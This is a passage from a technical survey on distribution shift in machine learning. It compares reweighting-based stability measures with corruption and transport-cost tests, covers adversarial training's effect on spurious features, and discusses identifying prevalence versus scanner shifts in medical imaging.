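where KL is the divergence of those reweighted data. It lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means that a tiny change in the mix would remove the finding. As a rule of thumb, they treat values above 0.6 as a warning, which corresponds to a KL divergence below about 0.51.

Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets with nearly the same regression line and the same p-value (0.002), illustrates the measure. The s-values are 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0, so only the second data set triggers the warning. If only the distribution of the explanatory variable may change, the second data set keeps its value of 0.63, but the first data set's value falls to 0 because no such change can remove its slope. Whether a finding is fragile can therefore depend on the kind of reweighting allowed.

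Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, apply the same idea to the risk of a model or a decision rule. Their stability measure is the smallest KL divergence at which the risk reaches the threshold r:

I(r) = the minimum of KL(Q‖P) over all Q under which the average loss is at least r.

Here P is the reference distribution and Q a reweighted version of it. A larger value means a more stable model. Searching through every possible reweighting would be hopeless, but the problem has an equivalent dual form with a single unknown number λ:

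I(r) = the maximum over λ of [λr − ln E(e^(λ × loss))],

where E is the average over the reference distribution. The solution also gives the most harmful mix, in which each case has a weight proportional to e^(λ × loss). Cases with higher losses gain weight, and a more demanding threshold needs a larger λ. To estimate I(r), a tester replaces E with the average over the available cases and searches for the best λ.

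In the running example, ten cases have a loss of 1 and 90 have a loss of 0, so E(e^(λ × loss)) is 0.9 + 0.1e^λ. For r = 0.20, the best λ is ln 2.25, or about 0.81, and the stability is 0.2 × 0.81 − ln 1.125, or about 0.044. Each error now has twice its original weight, and each correct case has about 0.89 times its original weight.

Estimates become unreliable when the threshold r is far above the average loss, because they then depend on rare cases with very high losses, and a sample may contain few or none of these. If r is higher than every loss in the sample, no reweighting of the sample can raise the average loss to r, so the estimate is infinite even if the population contains losses above r.

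Namkoong and colleagues work out how the estimation error depends on the number of cases, n, when losses have a long tail. For thresholds near the average, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many cases. For higher thresholds, the error shrinks more slowly. For example, if it shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), halving it takes 16 times as many cases. They prove that no other estimator can do much better across the distributions they consider.

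An error rate has no long tail, but its estimate is still imprecise when there are few errors. In the running example, the measured error rate is 10%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. The stability would be about 0.090 if the true error rate were 7%, and about 0.019 if it were 13%.

### Why reweighting single cases adds so little

The stability is 0.044, far below the 0.382 needed when group B has to grow as a whole. Both changes bring the error to 20%, but they differ in which cases can gain weight separately.

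| What may change | Cases that gain weight | KL divergence at 20% error |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of single cases | The 10 errors, each doubled | 0.044 |
| Shares of groups A and B | All 20 cases in B, each tripled | 0.382 |

Giving group B more weight adds weight to its 14 correct cases as well as its six errors, so much of the added weight does not increase the measured error. If each case can be weighted separately, all the added weight goes to errors, including any that count as errors only because someone mislabelled the case. The resulting population consists of cases that have nothing in common except that the model got them wrong, a mix that a hospital or a website is unlikely to encounter.

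With 0/1 loss, the result for single cases contains no information beyond the error rate. For an error rate e below the threshold, the stability is

r × ln(r/e) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − r)/(1 − e)),

and nothing else about the model enters the formula. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved the corresponding result for a fixed amount of reweighting. The model with the lower ordinary error also has the lower worst-case error, unless the worst case is already 100%. A tester who ranks classifiers this way could have skipped the reweighting and compared their error rates.

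Their remedy is to let the weights of whole groups change but not the weights of cases within a group. The user chooses the groups, for instance by class, subtype, or when and where someone collected the data. For small shifts, and with a divergence based on squared changes in weight, they show that

worst-case risk = ordinary risk + √δ × the standard deviation of risk between groups,

where δ is the allowed size of the shift. Two models with the same error rate can now get different results, because the one whose errors are concentrated in a few groups has the larger standard deviation. In the running example, the standard deviation between groups A and B is 0.10, while between single cases it is 0.30. The single cases differ more, so the same amount of reweighting does more damage.

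Hu and colleagues measured the effect on a real dataset called "adult". An ordinary classifier's error rate rose from 15.3% to 30.4% under the worst change in class frequencies with a KL divergence of up to 0.5. By the formula above, the worst reweighting of individual cases within the same limit would raise the error rate to about 59%.

The health-survey experiment by Namkoong and colleagues shows how the restriction can change the choice of model. They trained three classifiers on 2015 data to predict whether a low-income person had recently visited a doctor. They allowed shifts only in a few core variables, such as employment, Medicaid enrolment and home visits by health workers, and set the threshold at 44% error. The table also includes values from the formula for single cases.

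| Model | Test error | Stability, single cases | Stability, core variables only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 14.87% | 0.244 | 0.638 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.240 | 0.965 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.234 | 0.709 |

LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees, ranks narrowly first when the test reweights single cases, because it has the lowest error, but last when the test shifts only core variables. In the survey data from later years, LightGBM deteriorated substantially while random forest and logistic regression held up. Namkoong and colleagues traced this to LightGBM's heavy reliance on the number of home visits, which changed greatly over time. The core-variable measure was less successful at separating the other two models. Random forest scored much closer to LightGBM than to logistic regression, yet in later years it did about as well as logistic regression.

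The drawback of this restriction is that someone has to choose the right attributes. Suppose the testers in the running example had recorded only the weekday of each case, and the error rate was 10% on every weekday. No change in the mix of weekdays could then raise the error, so the stability would be infinite, even though growth in group B would still double the error. Adding attributes lowers the risk of missing the one that matters. But with enough attributes, every case becomes its own group, and the measure again reflects only the error rate.

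### Benchmark averages and changing prompts

A language model's benchmark score is also an average over a particular mix of questions. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) used 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models to study how well such averages reflect accuracy on different parts of a benchmark. For each model, they grouped questions for which its predicted answer probabilities were similar and computed its accuracy in each group.

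Their measure, Harmony, gives each group a weight that grows with the group's size and shrinks as its accuracy moves away from the overall average. Harmony is the entropy of these weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A high value means many groups of similar size have accuracies close to the average. In the running example, with groups A and B, Harmony is about 0.39.

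Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested whether low Harmony matters in practice by removing questions that were too similar to others, which made the benchmarks more balanced. Average accuracy changed substantially on PubMedQA, which has medical research questions and low Harmony, but stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions. Part of this difference arises because they removed more questions from benchmarks with lower Harmony.

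Harmony can also be low when the average isn't misleading. If the model in the running example were right on 90% of cases in both groups, the average would equal the accuracy on each group, and changing the mix wouldn't affect it. Harmony would still be only 0.72, because group A is four times as large as group B. The accuracy on each group is therefore more useful to someone who expects a particular change in the mix.

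The mix of requests changes once people use a model. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studied this with WildChat, a collection of a million real requests to OpenAI models. It split English requests by month, type of user and region. On a scale where values near 0 mean little overlap, requests from different periods averaged 0.54 and requests from different regions averaged 0.05.

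They then trained 81 versions of three small language models on requests from one setting, such as Tokyo, and tested them on requests from another, such as California. For comparison, they trained models on requests from the test setting. GPT-4o judged the models' responses head to head. Across 192 pairs of settings, the models trained on a different setting lost an average of 73% of these comparisons. When the settings were types of user, they lost 88%.

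A model can lose most comparisons by giving adequate but slightly worse answers, so these figures don't measure falls in accuracy. The comparisons also don't separate a change in proportions from the appearance of new kinds of request. Reweighting the Tokyo results could predict the California results if users in both places ask for the same things in different proportions, but not if users in California ask for things that nobody in Tokyo asked for.

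### Groups with no reference cases

Reweighting cannot estimate the error on a group that has no cases in the reference data, because there are no recorded losses to weight. Suppose that a new group C joins A and B in the running example, and that A and B keep their relative sizes. If C makes up 10% of cases, the total error could be anywhere from 9% to 19%, depending on the model's error rate on C. If the model got every case in C wrong, the total error would reach 20% once C made up about 11% of cases. The stability values above do not account for new groups, because the KL divergence is infinite for any mix that includes C.

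Training methods that rely on reweighting have the same limit. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) trained models on Waterbirds with and without the two minority groups (landbirds on water and waterbirds on land). The method that minimises the loss of the worst known group reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.2% with the minority groups in the training data, but only 27.6% without them. The failure was visible because the test images included all four groups. If the reference data had also lacked the minority groups, a tester would have seen only the groups on which the model did well. To learn about the missing groups, the tester would have to collect new cases or alter existing inputs, for instance by pasting the birds onto other backgrounds.

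## Why one kind of test cannot replace the other

The result of a reweighting test depends only on the model's losses on the reference inputs, while the result of a corruption test depends on how the model behaves near those inputs, whichever groups they belong to. Two models can therefore do equally well on one test and very differently on the other. Experiments with real models mostly support this, although some of the evidence is weaker than it first appears. A few training methods improve both kinds of robustness.

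### Differences that one test misses

The table compares the model from the running example with two variants. All three make ten errors in 100 cases. In the second model, the ten correct cases nearest to an error are a tenth as far from one as in the first. The third has the same distances as the first, but its error rate is 10% in both groups.

| Model | Errors in A and B | Squared distance to error, ten nearest correct cases | Transport cost of reaching 20% error | Share of group B at 20% error |
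|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 and 6 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 60% |
| Second | 4 and 6 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 60% |
| Third | 8 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | No share reaches it |

No reweighting test can distinguish the first two models, because they have the same loss on every reference case. Yet the second reaches 20% error at a hundredth of the transport cost needed for the first. A corruption test can't distinguish the first model from the third, though only the first performs worse when group B grows.

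KL divergence is infinite for any distribution that puts probability on inputs outside the reference support, so a search limited to finite divergence excludes altered inputs. Kuhn and colleagues explain that this restriction also makes the search practical, because it leaves only distributions on the sample's own points. Finding the worst case then becomes a finite convex program, which computers can solve reliably.

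Choosing a different divergence doesn't solve the problem. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, point out that some relatives of KL divergence, such as Burg entropy, do allow probability to move outside the support, but they allow the same amount however extreme the destination. Adding a speck of dust to an image and blacking it out completely would therefore have the same finite size.

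Rounding the inputs coarsely, so that altered inputs land on values already in the reference data, fails too, as an example from Gao and Kleywegt shows. They describe a photograph by the share of its pixels at each of 256 grey levels, and compare a copy that has lost some contrast with the true photograph and with a version too dark to show much detail. By KL divergence, the dark version is closer to the copy (2.33) than the true photograph is (5.05). By transport distance, the true photograph is much closer (30.7 against 84.0). KL divergence compares the share of pixels at each grey level only with the other image's share at that same level, so it ignores whether pixels moved to a neighbouring level or a distant one.

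### Why transport cost is a poor guide to group mix

Transport cost can at least represent both kinds of change, but it can differ greatly between a shift and a corruption that do equal harm. Suppose that groups A and B lie 10 units apart. Raising B from 20% of cases to 60% means moving 0.4 of the probability 10 units, for a transport cost of 0.4 × 10² = 40. The corruption that does equal harm has a transport cost of 0.05, which is 800 times smaller.

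A tester can't fix this by raising the limit on the total change to the data. If the 80 distant cases were each at a squared distance of 4 from an error, an attacker could make the model wrong on all 100 cases with a total change of 0.05 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.25. Any limit large enough to include the new group mix would then also include corruptions that leave no correct answers.

A search for the smallest harmful change to the data can consider every reweighting of the groups, but it will almost never return one. Turning a case the model gets right into the most similar case it gets wrong is never a larger change than turning it into an error from another group. The result therefore measures robustness to corruption, even though the search also allowed reweighting. Reweighting counts as a larger change in this search when the groups differ more, but real changes in proportions don't become rarer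 as groups become more different. A hospital's mix of patients can change in a day if it closes its children's ward, however little the children's records resemble the adults'.

When the groups are classes, transport cost is not a useful measure of shifts in their proportions. Blanchet and colleagues treat any change to an example's label as infinitely large. Moving inputs alone cannot turn healthy patients into sick ones, so even a slight rise in the frequency of a disease has an infinite transport cost.

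### The support of a population and of a sample

So far, "support" has meant the set of inputs in the reference data. The population those data came from also has a support, which is usually much larger.

Suppose the reference data are 100 patients and one input is blood pressure, measured to several decimal places. A second sample of 100 patients from the same population will almost certainly include readings absent from the first, so its KL divergence from the first is infinite even though the population has not changed. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) states that a limit on KL divergence around a finite sample excludes every continuous distribution. If the measurements vary continuously, this excludes the population itself. A limit on transport cost does not have this problem, and with a large enough sample it includes the true population with high confidence.

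Rare groups raise the same difficulty. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a random sample of 100 will miss it 37% of the time. If the group later grows, only its proportion of the population has changed, but a tester whose sample missed it will see it as a new group.

A corruption can stay inside the population's support. If a sensor's readings are normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of 1, and the sensor drifts by one unit, the KL divergence between the old and new populations of readings is only 1²/2 = 0.5. It is finite because every new reading was already possible. Measured from a finite sample of old readings, the divergence is infinite. Blanchet and colleagues define corruptions by changes in the observed samples, so the drift still counts as one. In practice, testers who reweight usually sort patients into coarse groups, such as ten-year age bands,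 so that a new patient falls into a group with recorded losses.

### Falling confidence as a warning

The mathematics does not settle whether models used in practice respond differently to the two kinds of change. Several studies are relevant, but few compare a pure corruption with a pure change in sub-population proportions.

*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* found that corruption lowers a network's confidence (the probability it assigns to its own answer) more than unseen subtypes do when both reduce accuracy by the same amount. The table breaks down the averages from the first section, 17.3 and 9.9 points, by image set.

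| Images | Accuracy lost (points) | Confidence lost, corruption | Confidence lost, unseen subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | About 30 | 18.6 | 10.8 |
| Living things, 17 categories | About 32 | 19.0 | 8.9 |
| Objects, 26 categories | About 39 | 23.1 | 16.2 |
| iNaturalist, 25 orders of species | About 13 | 8.3 | 3.8 |

The direction is the same in all four sets, although only three of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions were mild enough to match the small loss on iNaturalist. In the corruption tests on ImageNet, accuracy falls by about 1.6 points for every point that confidence falls. Confidence fell by 10.8 points on the new subtypes, so applying that ratio would predict an accuracy loss of about 18 points, but the actual loss was about 30.

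A test on unseen subtypes adds new cases instead of changing the proportions of familiar ones. If only those proportions had changed, a tester could have calculated the new accuracy and confidence from recorded results.

The size of the difference also depends on how the network was trained. The results in the table come from a ResNet-50 trained from random weights on only the broad categories. When the network had already been trained to distinguish ImageNet's thousand finer classes, its confidence fell by 14.5 points on the unseen ImageNet subtypes instead of about 11, with nearly the same loss of accuracy. Relative to lost accuracy, the two kinds of change then had similar effects on confidence. This is probably because a network trained only on the label "dog" gains little from distinguishing breeds, whereas one trained on the breeds can detect an unfamiliar one. The pretrained network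 was still overconfident on the new subtypes, but less so.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

Developers without correct answers for their new data can try to predict a model's accuracy from its outputs. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods on 29 sets of shifted data. For each set, they ranked the available models by predicted score and by true accuracy, then computed the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

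On CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, the ten methods averaged 0.746. Nine of them scored above 0.8, and one consistently ranked the models backwards. The averages were far lower on three sets that tested only a model's weak group, at 0.059 for Waterbirds (waterbirds on land), 0.042 for CelebA (blond men) and −0.248 for the chest X-rays in CheXpert (women who were ill).

The contrast is especially clear in one method, which compares the mix of classes a model predicts on new data with the known mix in the validation data and treats a large difference as a sign of errors. Its correlation was 0.980 on CIFAR-10-C and −0.960 on Waterbirds. The likely reason is that corruption doesn't change the true mix of classes, so any difference must come from mistakes. The Waterbirds test set, however, contains only waterbirds, which are the minority in the validation data. A perfect model would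 predict "waterbird" every time, so its predictions would differ most from the validation mix and it would get the worst predicted score.

Not every method makes that assumption, and Yu and colleagues suggest a broader cause. Models trained on CelebA learn to associate blond hair with women, so they misclassify blond men with high confidence, and methods that rely on confidence then fail. To check this, Yu and colleagues tested five of the methods on single categories of PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A single category is also a sub-population, but it has no strong misleading correlation, and the failure did not occur. The table also shows the average of the same five methods on the other sets.

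| Test data | All ten methods | The five methods tried on PACS categories |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.746 | 0.896 |
| Waterbirds | 0.059 | 0.294 |
| CelebA | 0.042 | 0.283 |
| CheXpert | −0.248 | −0.498 |
| PACS, single categories | Not tested | 0.637 to 0.786 |

The five methods do somewhat better than the full ten on Waterbirds and CelebA, but still far worse than on the PACS categories. This supports Yu and colleagues' explanation, but not conclusively, because the PACS test also changes the style of the pictures. If a model relies on a misleading cue for some group, a developer who has checked such a method only on corrupted images has little reason to trust it when that group grows. The method may work well for other groups.

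### When training against attacks harms a group

In adversarial training, developers alter the training examples at every step to mislead the current model, then train it on the altered versions. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that this can make a model rely more on spurious features, which tend to accompany the correct answer but don't determine it. They call the features that do determine it core features. In Waterbirds, the bird is a core feature and the background is a spurious one.

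They prove their main result for a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If σ² is the average squared error on unaltered inputs and ε the largest alteration that the attacker can make, the average squared error under attack is

L = c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖)²,

where c₁ = √(2/π), c₂ = 1 − c₁², and ‖θ‖ is the size of the weights. Adversarial training therefore accepts some ordinary error in exchange for smaller weights. How to measure their size depends on the attack. If the attack has a limit on its straight-line length, ‖θ‖ is the straight-line length of the weights. If the limit is on the largest change to any one feature, ‖θ‖ is the sum of the absolute weights. If the limit is on the sum of the changes, ‖θ‖ is the largest single weight.

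A small example shows why a spurious feature helps a model resist an attack. Suppose a core feature equals the quantity to predict, and a spurious background feature has always matched the core feature in training. The model can give the core feature a weight of 1, or give each feature a weight of 0.5, and predict equally well on the training data. The table shows how far an attack can push the prediction in each case.

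| Limit on the attack | Core feature only | Both features equally |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes | ε | 0.5ε |
| Straight-line length | ε | 0.71ε |
| Largest single change | ε | ε |
| Largest single change, background on twice the scale | ε | 0.75ε |

In the first two rows, the attacker must divide a fixed budget between two features, so using the background protects the model. In the third row, the attacker can change both features by the full amount, and the protection disappears. It returns in the fourth row because a background feature with larger values needs a smaller weight. If the background's relationship to the correct value later reverses, the contributions of the two features cancel, and the model that uses both predicts zero whatever the correct value is.

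Moayeri and colleagues then examined 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten trained against attacks with a limited ℓ2 norm (the Euclidean length of the change to the image) and ten against attacks with a limited ℓ∞ norm (the largest change to any pixel value). As a sign of how much each model relies on backgrounds, they used the difference in its accuracy between two versions of ImageNet-9, one with each background replaced by another from the same class and one with it replaced by a random background. This difference was larger than after ordinary training for nine of the ℓ2 models but only five of the ℓ∞ models. On Waterbirds, the gap in accuracy between common and rare combinations of bird and background was larger than after ordinary training for all ten ℓ2 models and six of the ℓ∞ models.

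The models most resistant to attack were also much less accurate overall, which complicates the comparison. At the strongest setting, a ResNet-50's ordinary ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.1%. But with random backgrounds, that model lost 18.9% of its accuracy on ImageNet-9, while the ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7%, so the attack-resistant model relied more on backgrounds even after allowing for its lower accuracy.

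The effect appeared only where the misleading correlation broke. On ImageNet-C, where noise and blur affect both object and background, accuracy fell roughly in step with ordinary accuracy. On ObjectNet, which contains photos of household objects taken at home from unusual angles, it fell further. Resistance to deliberate attacks therefore did not clearly help with common corruptions either, which is a reason to run separate tests even within the corruption family.

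The theorem assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which is plausible for a background but less so for colour. It also describes the average over a whole population, not training on a finite sample. The theory, including its condition about scale, doesn't explain why a few wider networks seemed to rely less on backgrounds after training against attacks that limit the largest change to any single input value.

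A later analysis may explain part of that. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, trained a linear classifier on clean data, used it to alter the data, and trained a second classifier on the altered version. They then tested both on data where the spurious feature no longer predicted the answer. The second classifier did worse than the first when the spurious feature was easier to separate into classes than the core feature and the two nearly always agreed in training. With a limit on the largest change, however, the second classifier did better if the correlation in training was moderate. It could do better even with a strong correlation if the core feature was easier to learn.

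The harm therefore depends on how separable the features are, which is hard to measure in real images. Wang, Pan and Wang used artificial data with two features for this reason. A developer who has trained a model against attacks has to test it on each group directly to find out whether the training helped or harmed that group.

### Models built for unfamiliar data

Blanchet and colleagues cite two studies for the claim that models robust to sub-population shifts can still be vulnerable to corruption. A sub-population shift changes the proportions of the same cases, but both studies used new datasets or new styles of image, so they support the claim only indirectly.

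*Generalized but not Robust?* (Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) compares ways of changing the training data. Its most striking result concerns a filter that discards the 90% of examples that simple models find easiest, on the theory that those examples teach shortcuts. Models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

| Test | Ordinary training | Filtered training data |
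|---|---|---|
| New cases from the same dataset | 89.6% | 62.6% |
| Other datasets, average | 61.7% | 65.8% |
| Altered inputs, average | 79.7% | 64.3% |

Filtering gave the best accuracy of any method on the other datasets but the worst on altered inputs, such as sentences with swapped letters or synonyms. Judging by average accuracy, alterations lowered the ordinary model's score by about ten points and did not lower the filtered model's. The filtered model's low score on altered inputs therefore seems to come from its low accuracy in general, not from special sensitivity to alterations. However, an attack that kept trying changes until one worked needed slightly fewer attempts on the filtered model (51.1 against 53.6).

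In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Out-of-distribution Generalization Models*, Zou and Liu (2023) attacked models trained with six methods meant to help with unfamiliar domains, such as sketches when the training images were photographs. On four of five image collections, accuracy under attack was 3% or less for every method tested. On the fifth, a set of coloured digits, the best method reached 10.7%. Ordinary training did about as badly, so these methods did not cause the weakness, but they gave almost no protection against attacks. A good result on a new domain would not have revealed this.

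The size of a network can also have opposite effects under different shifts. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) describes earlier work in which wider ResNet-18 networks had lower worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA, though greater width usually raises average accuracy. Other work found that larger models were more robust to natural changes in the inputs. Choosing the network size by one of these tests could therefore make the result on the other worse.

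### Methods that help with both

Some changes to training improve both kinds of robustness. When Gokhale and colleagues added five datasets to the training data for question answering, accuracy rose from 32.9% to 42.7% on unfamiliar datasets and from 59.5% to 61.0% on altered questions. Filtering lowered both, to 21.4% and 47.4%. For handwritten digits, both kinds of accuracy rose as the training set grew. But even when both results move in the same direction, they can move by different amounts. A developer could not have predicted the 1.5-point gain on altered questions from the gain of about ten points on unfamiliar datasets.

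Training can also target both kinds of robustness directly. The two methods that Zou and Liu designed to do this reached more than 53% average accuracy under attack on unfamiliar domains, where earlier methods had been close to zero. Xin et al. (2023), in *On the Connection Between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, adapted adversarial training by computing the alterations separately for each domain in the training data. They report better results both when a misleading correlation changed and when new kinds of feature appeared. These results are compatible with those of Moayeri and colleagues, who studied standard adversarial training, but they show that the conflict between the two kinds of robustness can be avoided.

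*Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* (2021) proves that a model which withstands small alterations to its training inputs will also do well on shifted data, provided the shifted distribution is within a certain transport distance of the training distribution. As with any transport measure, this distance increases with how far the data must move. In the running example, no guarantee of less than 20% error can extend beyond a transport cost of 0.05, because a corruption of that size already raises the error to 20%. With the groups 10 units apart, the model would have to withstand corruptions with 800 times that transport cost before such a guarantee covered the growth of group B to 60%.

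## Telling from data which kind of change has happened

When a model's error rises in use, the right remedy depends on the cause. If a disease has become more common, developers can often correct a diagnostic model by rescaling its predicted probabilities, without retraining it. If the hospital has bought a new scanner, the same rescaling could make the predictions worse, and the developers may have to correct the images or retrain the model. Without correct answers for the new data, developers have to infer the cause from the inputs and the model's outputs. Statistical tests can partly identify the cause for a large batch of data. Single cases are harder, because an unusual patient and a faulty record may have equally high losses.

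### Class frequencies and images

A prevalence shift changes the class frequencies, P(Y), but not the appearance of each class, P(X|Y), where X is the image and Y is the diagnosis. Castro and colleagues define it this way, as does *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026). The latter contrasts it with a change of imaging equipment, which changes P(X|Y) but not P(Y).

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for telling these changes apart without labels for the new data. The paper defines prevalence shift as a change that leaves P(Y|X), the probability of disease given the image, fixed, but that probability normally rises when a disease becomes more common. Suppose that a certain shadow is three times as common in X-rays of ill patients as in those of healthy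 ones. If 20% of patients are ill, a patient with the shadow is ill with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8), or 43%. If 40% are ill, the probability is 1.2/(1.2 + 0.6), or 67%, even though the X-rays within each class look the same as before. The method itself fits the usual definition, in which P(X|Y) stays fixed, because it changes only the number of reference images in each class.

It combines two statistical tests. An output test compares the model's predicted probabilities on the reference data with those on the new data. A feature test compares the images, using an encoder, a neural network that turns each image into a list of numbers. The test computes

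average similarity within the reference images + average similarity within the new images − 2 × average similarity between the two sets,

which is near zero if both sets come from the same distribution. To find out how large a value chance alone would produce, the test shuffles the images between the sets many times and recomputes the result.

Roschewitz and colleagues tried both kinds of test on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. The output test was better at detecting changes in class frequency, of which the feature tests detected fewer than half on average. The feature tests were better at detecting changes in the images. When the share of women in the chest X-rays changed, the output test detected less than 5% of the shifts, which is no better than chance because it raises a false alarm about 5% of the time when nothing has changed. When the mix of scanners changed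 in mammograms from 250 exams, the output test detected 25% of the shifts, while every feature test with a trained encoder detected at least 80%.

The feature test needs a suitable encoder. Two encoders trained with labels, including the diagnostic model's own, did not detect a fall in the share of women from 44% to 25% even in large samples, presumably because they keep mainly the information that helps with their own task. Encoders trained without labels, one of them only on everyday photographs, detected 85% of gender shifts with 250 images and all of them with 1,000. A detected shift may still be harmless, for instance if the model is equally accurate for men and women.

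To identify the kind of shift, the method uses the tests in sequence:

1. Run both tests. If neither finds a difference, stop.
2. Estimate from the model's outputs how common each class is in the new data.
3. Resample the reference data so that the classes have those frequencies.
4. Repeat the feature test. If the difference has disappeared, only the class frequencies changed.
5. If the difference remains, the images changed. Repeat the output test. If the outputs differed before the resampling but no longer do, the class frequencies changed as well, and the shift is mixed. Otherwise, only the images changed.

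For step 2, let w_i be the new frequency of class i divided by its old frequency, and p(i|x) the model's probability of class i for image x. If only the class frequencies changed and the model's probabilities are accurate, the right ratios satisfy

old frequency of class i = average over the new images of p(i|x) / [w₁p(1|x) + w₂p(2|x) + …]

for every class, because the division cancels the change in how common each kind of image is. The method searches for the ratios that come closest to this.

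The calculation is easier for a model that simply flags patients as ill. Suppose it flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, and 20% of the reference patients are ill. It flags 26% of the reference patients. If it flags 42% of new patients, and only the disease's frequency has changed, the share who are ill must be (0.42 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 40%.

A new scanner could also lead the model to flag 42% of patients. This would happen if 20% were still ill but the new images caused the model to flag 30% of healthy patients instead of 10%. Step 2 would still estimate that 40% were ill, which would now be wrong. The feature test could reveal that the images had changed, but the share of flagged patients would match after the resampling, so step 5 would wrongly report a mixed shift. The actual method compares all the predicted probabilities, not just the share above a cutoff, which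 makes an exact match less likely. An approximate match could still lead to the wrong conclusion.

In the experiments, the method was usually right if it had enough images.

| What changed | New images | Correctly identified, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Class frequencies | 500 | 85% |
| Class frequencies | 1,000 | 95% |
| Scanner or source of the images | 500 (mammograms: 250 exams) | 89% |
| Both class frequencies and images | 1,000 | 85% |

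Results for mixed shifts varied widely around the average. The method identified all of these shifts in the retinal photographs but only about three quarters of them in PadChest, one of the two collections of chest X-rays.

### Changed patients and changed scanners

If the method detects a change in the images, it can't determine whether different patients or different equipment caused it. Castro and colleagues explain this difficulty using a third variable, Z, for the patient's real anatomy, which the image X measures imperfectly. New kinds of patient change the distribution of Z, while a new scanner changes how X depends on Z. Nobody observes Z directly, so both appear as a change in X. If lungs look smaller on average, the patients may be smaller or the machine may use a different magnification.

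The method's categories therefore differ from the division into sub-population shifts and corruptions. A rise in the share of women falls into the same category as a damaged detector, while a rise in the share of ill patients falls into a different one, even though both rises are changes in proportion. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding recorded information, such as patients' ages. This helps with whatever the hospital records, but it won't reveal a fault that nobody logged.

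Their scanner tests illustrate how the reference data determine whether a change counts as reweighting or corruption. In PadChest, 40% of the X-rays come from a Philips scanner and 60% from another machine. To imitate a change of equipment, Roschewitz and colleagues varied the share of Philips scans. Suppose that it rises to 80%. Measured from reference data with both scanners, this is a reweighting, with a KL divergence of

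0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6) ≈ 0.33.

Another hospital might have collected its reference data before it bought a Philips machine. It could receive the same new images, but the Philips scans would lie outside the support of its reference data, so the divergence would be infinite. If 1% of its reference scans had come from a Philips machine, the divergence would be about 3.2.

A hospital can calculate the model's accuracy on the new mix by reweighting only if its reference data include Philips scans. If those scans made up 1% of 2,000 reference images, the hospital would have only 20 images from which to estimate the model's accuracy on them.

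Quality control can have the same effect. Castro and colleagues point out that selecting images by quality creates a mismatch like the one caused by changing scanners. If developers discard blurred X-rays when they assemble the reference data, ordinary blur will later count as a corruption. If they keep some, a later increase in blur is partly a change in the proportion of blurred images.

Roschewitz and colleagues created all their shifts by changing proportions, even those they describe as changes of scanner. Their results therefore don't directly show how well the method would identify a change to a scanner missing from the reference data. Images from such a scanner might differ more and so be easier to detect. But step 2 relies on the model's outputs, which may be unreliable on those images. A tester who can't identify the kind of change can instead use a measure that allows for both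 kinds at once.

### Minority cases and outliers

A single case has no distribution to test, so many methods rely on its loss. The loss may be high because the patient is of a kind that was rare in training, in which case the record should get more weight, or because of a typing error, in which case it should get none. *Domino* (2022), a method for finding groups on which a model fails, has tests for three causes: the group is rare, a misleading correlation does not hold in it, or it contains unusually many wrong labels.

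In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, rare cases can be hard to tell from wrong labels. The rare cases include blond men, whom models often misclassify. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) found blond people labelled as not blond, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes the labels as inconsistent and partly inaccurate. The loss is high both when a model misclassifies a blond man and when it correctly recognises a mislabelled blond woman, because both predictions contradict the label.

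Training methods that minimise the loss on the worst share of cases give extra weight to both corrupted records and under-represented groups. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested two such methods on COMPAS, a set of records for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. On the original 5,049 training records, both methods were less accurate than ordinary training, on average and in the worst group, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply during training. Zhai and colleagues then trained an ordinary model, removed the 200 records with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining records, the two methods were accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, the two methods became inaccurate and unstable again, while ordinary training was only slightly affected.

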